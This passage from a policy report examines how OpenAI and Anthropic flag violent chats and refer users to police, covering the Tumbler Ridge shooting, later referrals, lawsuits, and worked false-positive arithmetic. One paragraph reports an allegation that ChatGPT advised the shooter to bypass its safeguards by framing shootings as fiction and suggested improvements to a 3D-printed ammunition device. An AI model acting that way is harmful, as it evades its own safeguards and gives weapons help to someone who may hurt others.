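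The companies publish less about most other kinds of misuse. OpenAI's 2024 European report has a section on accuracy and the "possible rate of error" but gives no error rate. It cites a 42% improvement in a combined measure of precision and detection rate for the company's general moderation classifier, but not the starting point. OpenAI said it routinely evaluates the classifier's precision, so it presumably has a precision figure. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* describes human checks on automated tools and refers readers to separate data tables, but it doesn't state an error rate either.

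OpenAI did not give a false-positive rate or a detection rate for planned violence in its posts of August 2025 and April 2026. In the August post, it admitted that ChatGPT had sometimes failed to block harmful content, usually because a classifier underestimated how serious the content was, and said it was adjusting its thresholds. In neither post did it disclose how many chats the software sends to reviewers or what share of those chats reviewers dismiss. Outsiders could roughly estimate the software's precision from that share alone.

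## How companies came to report more users to the police, 2025–2026

Outsiders have learned the most about how OpenAI judges planned violence from a case in which it decided not to call the police. Over several days in June 2025, Jesse Van Rootselaar, a teenager from Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, described scenes of gun violence to ChatGPT. OpenAI's software flagged the account and sent it to human reviewers. According to *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*, The Decoder's summary of a Wall Street Journal report, about a dozen employees discussed the case, and some urged senior managers to contact the police. The managers decided against it, and OpenAI closed the account but told nobody outside the company, because it did not think the messages showed a "credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others".

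On 10 February 2026 Van Rootselaar, by then 18, killed her mother and younger brother at home. She then killed five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school and shot herself, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). Another 27 people were injured. OpenAI contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), the national police force, after it learned of the attack. Once her name became public, the company found that she had used a second ChatGPT account, and gave that to the police too.

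The automated search correctly flagged an account whose owner later killed eight people, and some of the employees who discussed her messages thought she might be dangerous. The error came when managers decided that the case did not meet their threshold for referral. The CIA had failed in a similar way in 2000, when it learned that Nawaf al-Hazmi had flown to Los Angeles and did not tell the FBI.

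The managers' decision was harder than it looks in hindsight. OpenAI has not disclosed how many similar accounts its staff were considering at the time, and almost no one who describes a shooting to a chatbot will carry one out. The attack came nearly eight months after the ban, so the managers may well have been right that nothing was imminent. If so, the fault lay in the threshold, because a company that waits for signs of imminent violence will not report someone who is still months from acting.

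Nobody knows whether a report in June 2025 would have prevented the attack, but it would have let the police look for evidence that OpenAI could not see. Van Rootselaar had allegedly simulated a mass shooting in a shopping mall on the gaming platform Roblox, and had joined online discussions of gun enthusiasts' videos. An officer could have started from her name and connected this activity with the chats, without a database combining everybody's records.

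After the ban, she opened another account, which OpenAI's software for catching returning banned users did not detect. The ban had probably seemed a reasonable compromise between doing nothing and calling the police. Mother Jones magazine later reported that ChatGPT had advised her to get around its safeguards by presenting mass shootings as fictional, and had suggested improvements to an ammunition device she had 3D-printed. OpenAI disputes how its critics have described her conversations.

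### How OpenAI changed its threshold

Canadian ministers met OpenAI two weeks after the shooting. On 26 February O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote to Evan Solomon, the minister for artificial intelligence, to set out what the company would do. She said OpenAI had made its referral criteria "more flexible" because a user may pose a risk of imminent violence without telling ChatGPT the target, means and timing. Under the new criteria, she wrote, OpenAI would refer the account it had banned in June 2025.

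A user who names a victim, a weapon and a date gives a reviewer about the strongest evidence of a plan that a chat can contain. OpenAI no longer requires all three, so it can report people who keep part of a plan to themselves. The change also puts more people at risk of being reported when they are angry, unwell or inventing a story, and mention no date because they have no plan. The outside experts OpenAI consults could make its judgements more accurate, but the company has not published any measurement of whether they do.

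O'Leary also promised a direct point of contact for the Canadian police and better detection of people who return after a ban. OpenAI would periodically reassess the thresholds at which its software flags possible violence. If it lowered both those thresholds and the referral threshold, its staff would have to make more of the hardest decisions.

According to O'Leary, OpenAI had begun working with experts on its criteria "several months ago", which puts the start of the revision before the attack. The shooting was therefore not the only reason for the change. But OpenAI promised only after the attack that it would now report this particular account. It also made further commitments then, which O'Leary linked directly to the ministers' demands. In the spring Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote to the people of Tumbler Ridge that he was "deeply sorry" the company had not alerted the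 police.

### More than 200 referrals

On 30 October 2026 OpenAI disclosed that it had made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September, or about two a day. Rijo (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that the company gave no figure for any earlier quarter, so nobody outside it can work out how fast referrals have grown. OpenAI also did not disclose which countries' authorities received the referrals, how many led to arrests or charges, or how many users and conversations they came from.

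The number of reports to police has probably risen, because OpenAI loosened its criteria and most publicly known cases date from 2026. Police experience in Brazil also suggests an increase. Brenno Andrade, who heads the cybercrime police in the state of Espírito Santo, said a case there in June was the first in the state, and only the third in the country, to begin with a report from an AI company.

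OpenAI wrote that "these referrals are making a positive difference in disrupting violent plots" and linked to two news reports as evidence. One was about Andrade's case, in which police arrested a farmer on 19 June, before the quarter began. Prosecutors had not charged him when the BBC reported on the case in September.

The other report concerned a cyberstalking case in South Palm Beach, Florida, possibly the one described in The Asia Business Daily's *US Man Who Told ChatGPT "I'll Kill My Ex-Girlfriend" Arrested*. In that case, a 25-year-old former financial analyst in Florida told ChatGPT in March that he would kill his former girlfriend by the end of the month, and noted places she often went. OpenAI reported him, and a court sentenced him to eight years' probation and two years of electronic monitoring.

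This is the best-supported referral among the public cases, because there was an identifiable victim and a court has ruled. But the user had given ChatGPT a target and a deadline, so OpenAI might well have reported him under its old criteria. The case is good evidence that some referrals are worth making, but it does not show that the extra referrals made under a lower threshold are worthwhile.

To learn that, OpenAI would have to find out what happened after each referral. FBI analysts did something similar in 2006 with a sample of the NSA's tips, and judged 1.2% of them significant. A sample of 200 referrals would be much easier to check, provided the police were willing to report back. OpenAI has promised a safety report every six months, starting in early 2027, but has not committed to publishing the outcomes of referrals.

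### The people the companies reported

A 36-year-old farmer living near São Gabriel da Palha, Brazil, wrote to ChatGPT for about two months about killing his eight-year-old son, attacking other people and taking his own life, according to the police. *Ele contou ao ChatGPT que queria matar o filho e foi preso* (Diniz, 2026) reported that he also asked about the effects of toxic substances and wrote that he had once offered someone money to kill both him and the boy. OpenAI told the FBI, which told the Brazilian authorities, and the tip reached the state police on 16 June. They believed he meant to act by 20 June and arrested him on 19 June.

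Officers found four bottles of unidentified substances and a rope tied in a noose, according to InternetUA's *Бразильця заарештували після того, як він розповів ChatGPT, що хоче вбити сина* (2026), a Ukrainian version of a BBC report. Andrade said everything OpenAI had told the police proved true when they arrived. On 13 August, after the farmer had spent 54 days in custody, a court ordered his release because the police had still not finished their investigation. He now has to wear an electronic tag and stay away from his son and the boy's mother.

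The farmer denies intending to harm his son. His lawyer, Pedro Paulo Pessi, said that if talking nonsense to an AI were a crime, everyone would have to go to prison. He also objected that OpenAI had given investigators only his client's messages, without ChatGPT's replies. The police confirmed this, and OpenAI did not explain why when the BBC asked.

Without the missing replies, an investigator cannot tell whether the farmer raised the subject of poison himself or was answering a question, or whether the conversation had begun as a story. Maíra Fernandes, a criminal lawyer, told the BBC that a court needs the entire correspondence. OpenAI asks its own reviewers to read flagged messages in context, so it had good reason to give the police the same context. It may have been trying to protect the farmer's privacy, but the replies it withheld were the less private half of the conversation.

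In September investigators were still examining his phone, partly to learn whether he had really approached a hired killer. If he had, OpenAI may have saved a child's life. Otherwise, it may have reported a suicidal man who was describing fantasies, though nobody could be sure he would never have acted on them. Every attempt to count false positives among referrals has the same problem, because the police step in before anyone can see what the person would have done.

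The first widely reported arrest to follow a referral by Anthropic was in Florida. According to Constantin (2026), in *‘You are never truly anonymous’*, a woman wrote to Claude on 26 September that she would "shoot up" the Lee County Sheriff's Office. The next day she wrote that she had got a new gun. Anthropic's software flagged the messages, human reviewers read them, and the company told the authorities. Deputies arrested her at home without incident. The sheriff said she told investigators that she used AI like a "diary". Prosecutors filed a felony charge on 30 September, and the court set her arraignment for 2 November. She is not known to have been convicted.

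She faces a charge of making a written threat. TechSpot's *Florida woman used Claude as a diary* (2026) explained that the Florida law requires a person to send or post the threat in a way that lets someone else see it. A defence lawyer could argue that she was writing to a machine. A prosecutor could reply that Anthropic's privacy policy allowed it to disclose messages to the police, and that people did read hers. But even a conviction would not show that she had planned an attack, since the offence is the threat itself. Counting arrests or convictions would therefore overstate how accurately referrals identify future attackers.

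Anthropic had already reported a user in San Francisco that August. *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (Brinsa, 2026) summarises a San Francisco Standard report about a man who told Claude on a Friday afternoon that he had bought a rifle and named Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as his target. Anthropic banned him and notified the police at nine o'clock the following Tuesday. The man told the newspaper he had been joking, and by 4 September the police had not arrested or charged him. An Anthropic spokesperson called the episode "our safeguards process working as intended". That is hard to accept without an explanation of the delay, since three days is a long time to wait if the danger was serious enough to report.

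In a third case, a user in South Korea threatened Anthropic's headquarters. Radar Digital's *Threat made to Claude mobilizes FBI and South Korean police* (2026) reported that the company gave his messages and personal data to the FBI. South Korean police visited him and found no dangerous materials. In this case and the one in San Francisco, Anthropic was judging threats against its own staff or offices. It has every right to protect them, but reviewers may find it harder to judge impartially when the threatened people are their colleagues.

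French police used much more force on 3 April 2026, when officers from RAID, an elite police unit, arrested a 37-year-old man in Strasbourg. He had asked ChatGPT how to get a gun to kill an intelligence agent. Particle News reported that the FBI had alerted the French authorities, but it is not clear how the FBI learned of the exchange. The police found no weapon, and prosecutors dropped the case because he had only asked an AI questions. He had a history of psychiatric problems and went from custody into involuntary hospital treatment. If OpenAI did report him, the referral may have brought an ill man to the attention of doctors, but only through an arrest by armed police.

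Anthropic's published policies give it more discretion to report users than OpenAI's do. Its privacy policy lets it share personal data with the police when it believes in good faith that this is "reasonably necessary" to prevent serious harm to people or property, even if the harm is not imminent. Brinsa objected that such policies describe what Anthropic may do but not who decides, how quickly or by what standard. Without a published standard, a user who says he was joking has no criteria to cite when he contests the decision to report him.

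### The lawsuits and the duty to warn

On 21 September 2026 the Province of British Columbia and a local school board sued OpenAI and Altman in a federal court in California. Sharma (2026), in *B.C. sues OpenAI*, counted it as the 38th Tumbler Ridge case in that court, after seven suits by families in April and thirty more on 2 September. The province wants OpenAI to pay public costs of the attack, including policing, health care, and the demolition and replacement of the school.

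The province's first claim is that OpenAI had a duty to warn the police. It relies on *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California*, in which California's Supreme Court held in 1976 that a psychotherapist may have to take reasonable steps to protect someone a patient seriously threatens. The province alleges that OpenAI's reviewers identified a credible risk and recommended telling the RCMP, and that the company's leaders refused. No court has yet applied such a duty to an AI company.

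OpenAI's position was somewhat like a therapist's, because it learned of a possible danger through a private conversation and employs people to judge such dangers. The families see its failure as more than an honest mistake about a difficult case, and have accused the company of negligence and of aiding and abetting the shooter. If the allegation about the reviewers is true, the company cannot say that its staff overlooked the risk.

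OpenAI asked the court on 7 December to dismiss the suits. The company denied having the "special duty to warn" that a therapist has when a patient seriously threatens someone easy to identify, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026), which relayed a TechCrunch report. OpenAI had earlier argued that the cases belonged in British Columbia.

Both parts of the comparison with a therapist can be disputed. A therapist has usually met the patient and can ask questions, while OpenAI's reviewers read messages from a stranger. A threat against a particular person identifies whom the police should protect, but scenes of gun violence may not. In February O'Leary had written that the company saw no "credible and imminent planning" in the account it banned. The court will have to decide how much these differences matter. It may also have to decide whether OpenAI's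 promises created a duty, because the province separately claims that the company publicly undertook to detect and refer threats and then did so carelessly.

Under that second theory, a company could become liable because it promised to look for threats or because its reviewers read a worrying chat, so it could reduce its risk by promising less and reviewing less. A company that kept reviewing chats would have an incentive to report anything that might later look like a warning. A court could avoid both results by asking whether the company followed a reasonable process, rather than whether it guessed correctly.

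OpenAI also defended ChatGPT's behaviour. It told the court that the chatbot had turned down Van Rootselaar's prompts over 1,800 times and had urged her more than 500 times to seek professional help. The company accused the plaintiffs of quoting her conversations selectively. These figures help OpenAI answer the claim that its product encouraged her, but they help much less with the claim that it should have warned the police, because a user refused that often ought to be easy to notice. How damaging this is depends partly on what ChatGPT refused and how many of the refusals came after the ban.

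### The fight over the chat logs

Until December, outsiders had to rely on OpenAI's account of the conversations and on leaks to journalists. Weichel (2026) reported in *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history* that British Columbia's attorney general said the company had refused to give the province the shooter's chat history. OpenAI was also challenging an order from the province's privacy commissioner to produce documents, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026).

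On 3 December Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley refused to keep the logs sealed. She found that OpenAI and Altman had not given specific, compelling reasons that outweighed the public's interest in access. She wrote that a "blanket" request was particularly inappropriate because the press had already published many of the messages. She ordered the documents released on 8 December, but let the parties withhold advice about making weapons and explosives while they negotiated detailed redactions. Faisal (2026), in *Judge Orders OpenAI to Release Tumbler Ridge Shooter's ChatGPT Logs*, reported that the plaintiffs would file amended complaints the same day, quoting the chats at length. The ruling does not decide whether OpenAI is liable.

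OpenAI had argued that the Stored Communications Act, an American law that restricts the disclosure of electronic communications, protected the logs. Corley found that the company had not shown that the Act applied to ChatGPT, as The News International's *OpenAI ordered to disclose Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT records in California lawsuits* (2026) also noted. If courts eventually decide that the Act does not cover chats with an AI, all users will lose one possible legal limit on companies giving their chats to the police, and they will depend more on the companies' own policies.

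### Why the two mistakes get such different attention

The logs will let journalists and lawyers closely examine OpenAI's decision not to report Van Rootselaar. Nobody can examine its decisions to report other users in the same way, and publishing those users' chats would add to the harm if they were innocent. This difference could lower a company's threshold for reporting. A reviewer who fails to report a future killer may see that decision argued over in court and in the newspapers, while one who reports a harmless user will probably hear nothing more about it. The user may not know why the police came, and may not want to tell a reporter even if he does.

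Strong evidence supports the first half of this argument. All 38 lawsuits concern a report that OpenAI did not make. Within about two weeks of the attack, OpenAI executives had met several Canadian ministers and committed in writing to changes. Meanwhile, OpenAI made more than 200 referrals in a single quarter, but only a handful of its cases are publicly known. Police arrested someone in most of those, so they are a poor sample for estimating how often the company is wrong.

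It is less certain how much this pressure has changed the companies' decisions. OpenAI's managers must have known in June 2025 that a missed attack would be a disaster for the company, and they still chose not to call the police. They began revising the criteria before the shooting, for reasons that O'Leary did not fully explain. TechSpot connected Anthropic's report of the woman in Florida with the lawsuit British Columbia had filed a few days earlier. But Anthropic had reported the man in San Francisco before that suit, and a threat to attack a sheriff's office followed by news of a gun would worry most reviewers even without this pressure.

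Companies also face pressure to report fewer users. O'Leary stressed the privacy of "the vast majority of people who use our tools responsibly", and a company that sells a private assistant has a commercial reason not to seem like an informer. Some users whom the police stopped have attracted public sympathy, especially the farmer in Brazil. Fernandes warned that without better ways to separate threats from fantasies, the police could investigate anyone whose words an AI had interpreted as dangerous. Patricia Peck, a specialist in digital law, described a standard close to the one OpenAI has relaxed. She told the BBC that a duty to act arises when there is a definite victim, the means to carry out the plan and an immediate risk.

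A lower threshold may be right. Eight people died in the attack that led to the families' lawsuits, and many parents would accept a large number of unnecessary police visits to prevent another like it. Whether that is fair depends on what the police do. A short conversation with an officer is a small harm, but 54 days in jail is not, and OpenAI had no control over how long the Brazilian authorities held the man it reported. A company that sends referrals to many countries has to set its threshold without knowing which of these responses a user will face.

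## What the false-positive arithmetic gives for chats

OpenAI has described how its staff handle a flagged chat, but not how often the flags or referrals are right. A worked example shows what that accuracy depends on. Its error rates and number of dangerous users are assumptions made for illustration, and only the total number of users is realistic. In July 2026 OpenAI announced that it had more than 1 billion active users (BNN Bloomberg, *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users*, 2026). By early December ChatGPT alone had more than 1.2 billion weekly users, according to DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, a Chinese report that cites Bloomberg.

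### One billion users in one quarter

Suppose that 1 billion people use a chatbot during one quarter and that 1,000 of them are planning violence, a base rate of one in a million. Software flags 90% of the real cases and 0.1% of everyone else. Reviewers read the flagged chats and pass on 80% of the real cases and 1% of the innocent ones. Investigators then examine the remaining accounts more closely and refer 90% of the real cases and 1% of the innocent people to the police.

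| After this stage | Real cases left | Innocent people left | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 900 | about 1,000,000 | 0.09% |
| Human review | 720 | about 10,000 | 7% |
| Investigation | 648 | about 100 | 87% |

The software's list would be useless to the police on its own, since it has more than 1,000 innocent people for every dangerous one. Two more stages narrow it to 748 people, of whom 648 are planning violence. By the formula for staged tests, the three stages multiply the odds by 900, 80 and 90, which raises them from one in a million to about 6.5 to one.

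The system misses 352 of the 1,000 real cases. The software fails to flag 100 of these, and the company's staff dismiss the other 252 after reading the chats. If one of those 252 people later carried out an attack, the company would be in the position OpenAI was in after the Tumbler Ridge shooting.

Reviewers would have to examine about 11,000 users a day. At five minutes each, that is more than 900 hours of reading, or full-time work for about 115 people, weekends included. Investigators would receive almost 120 cases a day and the police about eight. In August 2025 OpenAI described its reviewers as a small team, so unless the team has grown much since, it probably receives far fewer flags. The company may have set a stricter threshold, which would miss more real cases, or it may use a language model to screen flags before a person sees them.

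The assumed error rate for the software is also strict, because it covers everything a person writes in three months. For someone who sends 300 messages in that time, a 0.1% chance of a false flag over the quarter means an error rate of about one in 300,000 per message. At the 0.05% rate of Anthropic's weapons classifiers, a user with 300 queries would have a 14% chance of at least one flag if errors occurred at random. In practice errors probably cluster, so the software repeatedly flags some people, such as a crime novelist, and never flags most others.

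### When the investigators make the reviewers' mistakes

The investigators' 1% false-positive rate is the least certain number in the example. The 10,000 innocent people who reach them are those whose chats already looked dangerous to both the software and a trained reader. One of them might be a man who has spent weeks describing in detail what he would like to do to a former colleague. An investigator who reads more of his chats will find more of the same fantasy, and may take the repetition as confirmation.

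Suppose whatever misled the reviewers also misleads the investigators, so the investigators refer 20% of the innocent people to the police instead of 1%. They would then refer about 2,000 innocent people along with the 648 real cases, and precision would fall from 87% to 24%. The police would visit about three innocent people for every dangerous one, even though the software and the reviewers had performed exactly as before.

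The same thing can happen one stage earlier. If the reviewers tended to share the software's mistakes and passed on 10% of innocent people instead of 1%, the investigators would receive 100,000 of them. At the 20% rate, they would refer 20,000, and precision would be about 3%. A language model that screens another model's flags seems especially likely to share its mistakes, though nobody has published a measurement of this for planned violence.

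To avoid repeating the reviewers' mistakes, investigators need a different kind of evidence, such as whether the man has bought a gun or been seen near his former colleague's house. An AI company usually cannot get this evidence but the police often can, so the most independent test may come only after the referral. The police therefore have reason to treat a referral as a lead to check, starting with their own records, before they decide whether a visit is needed.

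### If the real cases are rarer or more common

Nobody knows how many chatbot users are planning violence at any time, so the table varies the number of real cases tenfold in each direction while keeping the original error rates. The last column uses the investigators' 20% rate.

| Real cases among 1 billion users | Real cases referred | Precision with independent mistakes | Precision when investigators share the reviewers' mistakes |
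|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 65 | 39% | 3% |
| 1,000 | 648 | 87% | 24% |
| 10,000 | 6,480 | 98% | 76% |

The reviewers' workload is almost the same in every row, because nearly all the flags are false even where real cases are most common. A company therefore cannot tell how many dangerous users it has from the number of flags.

The number of referrals is not much more informative. With only 100 real cases and independent mistakes, the company in the example would refer about 165 people, close to the 200 or so that OpenAI referred in the third quarter. That does not mean 39% of OpenAI's referrals were right, as in the example. The same 200 referrals could have come from a stricter system that was nearly always right but missed hundreds of dangerous people, or from a laxer one whose referrals were nearly all wrong.

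The example also assumes that people who plan violence tell the chatbot enough for the software to detect them. Suppose half of them never mention their plans, so the software catches 45% of the real cases instead of 90%. If the mistakes are independent, precision falls only to 76%, but the number of real cases the company refers halves, to 324 of the 1,000.

### How often violent talk comes before violence

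The base rate a reviewer needs is the share of people talking about violence who go on to commit it. Studies of past attackers, many of whom told someone what they intended, instead measure the share of attackers who talked about violence beforehand, which can be very different. If all 1,000 dangerous users in the example described their plans, and one in every thousand other users wrote something equally alarming without meaning it, every attack would have had a warning, but only about one warning in 1,000 would have been real.

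To measure the second share, researchers would have to start with people who wrote about violence and find out what they did next. AI companies have the chats but not the outcomes. They could ask the police about a sample of users whom reviewers had judged harmless, but this would give the police those users' names. Studying only the users they reported wouldn't solve the problem, because the police stepped in and may have changed what those users did next.

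Researchers would also have to decide what counts as a real case. The Brazilian farmer could be a true or a false positive, depending on whether "planning violence" requires a settled intention. A company that counts anyone with a worrying object at home as a real case will report much higher precision than one that counts only people who are convicted.

### How well software judges intent from text

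The nearest public measurement comes from company reports under a temporary European Union law. The law allowed email and messaging services to scan private messages for child sexual abuse, on condition that they reported how often their tools were wrong. One company that reported was Yubo, a social app that scans text for grooming, in which an adult wins a child's trust in order to abuse the child. Detecting grooming, like detecting planned violence, requires judging what someone intends.

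According to the European Commission's *Implementation of Regulation (EU) 2021/1232* (2025), Yubo's moderators took no action on 20% of the cases that its software flagged in 2023 and 13% in 2024. The Commission called the 2024 result an "accuracy rate" of 87%, but that figure is the precision.

This is encouraging evidence that software can find harmful intent in conversation, but the same method would probably do worse at finding planned violence, because groomers use recognisable techniques and there are many examples to learn from. NCMEC received 106,069 grooming reports concerning the EU in 2024. Yubo also treated its moderators' decisions as correct. If moderators tend to agree with a flag because the software raised it, the true precision is lower. A company could test for this by having moderators judge a mix of flagged and unflagged conversations without knowing which were which.

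Yubo's figure also depends on how common grooming is on its service, which Yubo did not report. Suppose one conversation in 1,000 involved grooming and a tool detected it with 87% precision. With the same error rates, the tool's precision would be less than 1% for something that occurred in one conversation in a million.

A high accuracy figure from research is even harder to apply to chats. The Commission cited a review by Leiva-Bianchi and colleagues (2025), which found that machine learning could detect grooming with 92% accuracy, meaning that 92% of all its decisions were right. If a tool wrongly flagged 8% of innocent people, it would flag 80 million of the billion users in the example.

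### What the other message scanners reported

Four other companies reported under the same law, mostly about images and videos. They did not measure the same thing:

| Company | Error figure, 2023 | Error figure, 2024 | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 1.14% | 0.54% | Items flagged by hash matching that reviewers did not confirm |
| Meta | 0.32% | 0.12% | Items the company acted on and later restored, or whose account penalties it reversed |
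| LinkedIn | 0% | 0% | Account penalties reversed after an appeal (there were none to count) |
| Microsoft | none | none | Too little data, according to the company |

These percentages are shares of the flags or penalties. They are not false-positive rates in the usual sense, because they don't directly show how many innocent messages the software examined.

Meta's figure is a minimum because it leaves out mistakes that nobody successfully appealed. Users appealed about 254,500 of the 3.6 million decisions in 2023, and Meta reversed 11,600. That is 0.32% of all its decisions but 4.6% of those that users appealed. If innocent users were more likely to appeal than guilty ones, and Meta decided the appeals correctly, the true error rate was between the two. An AI company could produce an equally low figure by counting only the banned users who won their appeals.

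Google's method is better because reviewers checked the flagged items directly, but its figures are also hard to interpret. In 2024, only 10 of its 1,834 flagged items failed the check, yet it reinstated 19 accounts after appeals. The Commission could not draw any conclusion from the appeals because the companies had not explained why they reversed their decisions.

Microsoft did not report an error rate, but it did report how many items it scanned, which companies disclose less often. It checked 9.6 billion items in 2024 and identified just over 26,000 as abuse material, or about one in 370,000. That is within a factor of three of the base rate assumed for violent chatbot users. The search still works when the material is this rare because Microsoft's PhotoDNA, the most widely used tool for matching known images, has an estimated false-positive rate of at most one in 50 billion. At that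 rate, scanning 9.6 billion items should produce, on average, less than one false match. Some of the items that Google's reviewers rejected may have been correct matches to images that did not belong on the list.

A search for new images has no such advantage. The Commission wrote that Thorn's classifier could be set to 99% precision, "meaning a 0.1% false positive rate". These are different quantities, and both figures can be true only if at least one image in 11 is illegal. At the base rate on Microsoft's services, a classifier that wrongly flagged 0.1% of harmless images would produce about 370 false flags for every true one, even if it caught every illegal image. This mistake in an official report on error rates is a good reason for AI companies to publish counts, so that readers can calculate the rates themselves.

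### From a correct flag to a useful police report

Police forces judged the reports by a different standard, which was whether they concerned anything criminal under national law. In 2024 Germany's federal police received 205,728 reports through NCMEC, and only 106,353 of them, about 52%, met that standard, according to the German interior ministry's press release *Sexueller Missbrauch von Kindern* (2025). The federal police passed cases on to state forces 16,000 times, their president said in heise online's *Sexual abuse*.

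The German figure and the low error figures from Google and Meta can both be right. The German reports came from many companies, and a reviewer may correctly find that an image breaks a company's rules or American law even if it is not a crime under German law. EDRi (2023), a network of digital rights groups, gave two examples of harmless material that companies report: pictures of naked children on a beach, and intimate messages that teenagers willingly send each other.

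Several reports can concern one suspect, so the 16,000 figure also doesn't mean that only 8% of the reports were useful. Denmark received 10,918 reports in 2024 and opened 2,097 cases. The German government defended the system in a written answer published by the Bundestag (2025), saying that a considerable share of the crimes police solve in this field already depends on such reports. Even if half the reports are irrelevant, they can still be valuable as a whole if the police can sort them with little effort.

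Nobody has publicly traced the German reports through to verdicts. In *Effiziente Strafverfolgung im digitalen Raum*, a parliamentary question from the far-right AfD party, Rupp, Jünger and colleagues (2026) asked how many of the 106,353 relevant reports had led to investigations, searches, charges or convictions. In *Chat control evaluation report*, Breyer made the lack of any link to convictions a central complaint against the Commission. The Commission conceded that its data were "insufficient" to determine whether the scanning was proportionate, but saw no sign that it was disproportionate. Breyer's argument is stronger, because a failure to collect evidence of harm is weak evidence that there was none.

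Meister (2026) reported in *Weiterhin massenhaft Hinweise auf Kindesmissbrauch* that the law had expired by June 2026 and that the president of the European Parliament was trying to revive it. German police were still receiving more than 10,000 reports a month. Many reports had always come from other kinds of online services.

Countries differ over whether a threat typed to a machine is a crime, which widens the gap between an AI company's judgement and the police's when the company refers a user for planned violence. Prosecutors dropped the case of the man in Strasbourg, but counting his referral as a mistake for that reason judges it by French criminal law rather than by whether he was dangerous.

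### Which objections from the terrorism debate still apply

Schneier argued that data mining works best when there is a clear profile of what to look for, a reasonable number of cases each year, and false alarms do little harm. Chat scanning for planned violence still fits the first two conditions poorly. In the example, real cases are ten times rarer than in the earlier search of a million people for terrorists. If the first stage wrongly flagged 1% of innocent users instead of 0.1%, it would send reviewers 110,000 people a day.

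The shortage of past attackers now hinders testing the software more than building it. TIA's successors would have needed examples to learn a pattern of purchases. A language model can follow a written description of a threat without having seen hundreds of attackers' chats. But the company still needs real cases to measure how many the model misses, and it has very few.

Chats pose a particular difficulty because innocent people write things that resemble what the software is meant to detect. Hardly anyone buys bomb ingredients and takes flying lessons as a joke, but people write thrillers, rehearse arguments with a hated boss and say they could kill someone.

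The critics' case is still weaker for chats, because users can state their intent. Many innocent people buy fertiliser, so a purchase hardly changes the odds that the buyer is dangerous. Far fewer innocent people tell a chatbot whom they will kill, where and on what day, so a message like that changes the odds more. Harper's objection that each further stage collects more data is also weaker, because an AI company already has the data. But its employees do read private conversations that nobody would otherwise have opened.

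Using several stages answers the critics' simplest calculations only to the extent that the stages make different mistakes. Evidence on whether they do is no better than it was in 2009. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has published how often its investigators clear people its reviewers suspected, so outsiders cannot tell whether the 87% or the 24% is closer to the truth.

### How much error each response can bear

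The third of Schneier's conditions, the cost of a false alarm, depends on what the company does with a flag. Suppose we would accept a response that wrongly affected N innocent people for each real case it reached. The precision it needs is then

required precision = 1 / (1 + N)

The values of N below are again illustrative, and they are moral judgements rather than measurements:

| Response | Innocent people we would accept per real case | Precision required | Precision in the example |
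|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing an answer | 10,000 | 0.01% | 0.09% after the software |
| Banning the account | 50 | 2% | 7% after human review |
| A police visit | 1 | 50% | 87% after investigation, or 24% with shared mistakes |

With these values, the company can refuse answers based on the software alone and ban people after one human review. Even the system whose investigators forward 20% of innocent people is accurate enough for both. It falls short only when the response is a police visit, so whether the stages make different mistakes matters most for police referrals.

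The police visit is also the hardest row to fill in, because the company does not control what the police do. Someone who pictures a short, polite conversation might accept five mistaken visits for each real case, so a precision of 17% would be enough. But if they picture an armed team at the door, as in Strasbourg, or 54 days in custody, as in Brazil, they might want at least ten correct referrals for each mistaken one. That requires a precision of 91%, which is more than the example achieves even with independent mistakes.

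Mild responses can do less good when the flag is right, so fewer mistakes are worth accepting. A refusal withholds one answer, and Van Rootselaar opened a second account after her ban. Mistakes also matter more when they are repeated. Schneier observed that cardholders do not resent calls from the bank's fraud department as long as they are infrequent, but a historian of the Holocaust whose questions a chatbot refused every day would have a serious complaint.

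Some measures fall between a refusal and a referral. OpenAI announced in October 2026 that ChatGPT would be able to end a conversation when someone keeps fixating on hurting another person, as Rijo reported. For an innocent user, losing the conversation is annoying but easily repaired, while a dangerous user loses a source of help or encouragement. Error rates don't show whether ending the conversation would calm an angry person or make him angrier.

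### The figures outsiders would need

To compute the precision of a company's referrals, outsiders need only two numbers: how many people it referred, and how many of them turned out to be real cases under a stated definition. To find out where the mistakes arise and how many dangerous people the system misses, they need more. For each quarter, and for planned violence separately from other misuse, a company would have to publish:

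1. The number of users and conversations that the software checked.
2. The number of different users it flagged. A count of flagged messages would mix up one novelist with many suspects.
3. The number of flagged users whom reviewers dismissed, warned, banned or passed to investigators.
4. The number whom investigators cleared and the number they referred, by country.
5. What the police found in each case, as far as they will say, including the cases in which they found nothing and those in which nobody knows.
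6. The number of users who appealed, the number who succeeded, and the reasons.
7. The results of blind checks in which a second reviewer judges a random sample of both flagged and dismissed chats without knowing the first decision.
8. The number of invented threats that testers sent through the system and the number it caught at each stage, together with any real attacks by users whom it had missed or dismissed.

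The third and fourth items would show how many cases each stage clears, but only the outcomes in the fifth and the checks in the seventh could show whether it clears the right people. A company that reported very few referrals might have to combine its figures for some countries so that nobody could identify the people referred.

OpenAI reports that in the first half of 2026 it received 620 government requests for user data other than chat content, 146 requests for content and 28 emergency requests. It gives no comparable table for the flags, reviews and referrals that it starts itself. Its planned safety report will include "relevant data", but Rijo noted that the company had not said which measures it would contain.

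Even complete figures would be of limited use if every company counted differently. To prevent this, the EU wrote a standard reporting form for companies that scan messages. None of the five companies used it for 2024. They said it had become available only towards the end of the reporting period. As a result, the Commission had to compare Google's rejected flags with Meta's successful appeals.

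## The safeguards on chat scanning as of December 2026

The official bodies that proposed safeguards between 2004 and 2008 wrote them for government agencies. No law requires OpenAI or Anthropic to follow the whole list, but the companies have adopted parts of it. The table compares the 12 safeguards with what the two companies had disclosed about scanning and referrals by early December 2026. "Not disclosed" means only that outsiders cannot tell whether the safeguard is in place.

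| Safeguard | Practice | In place? |
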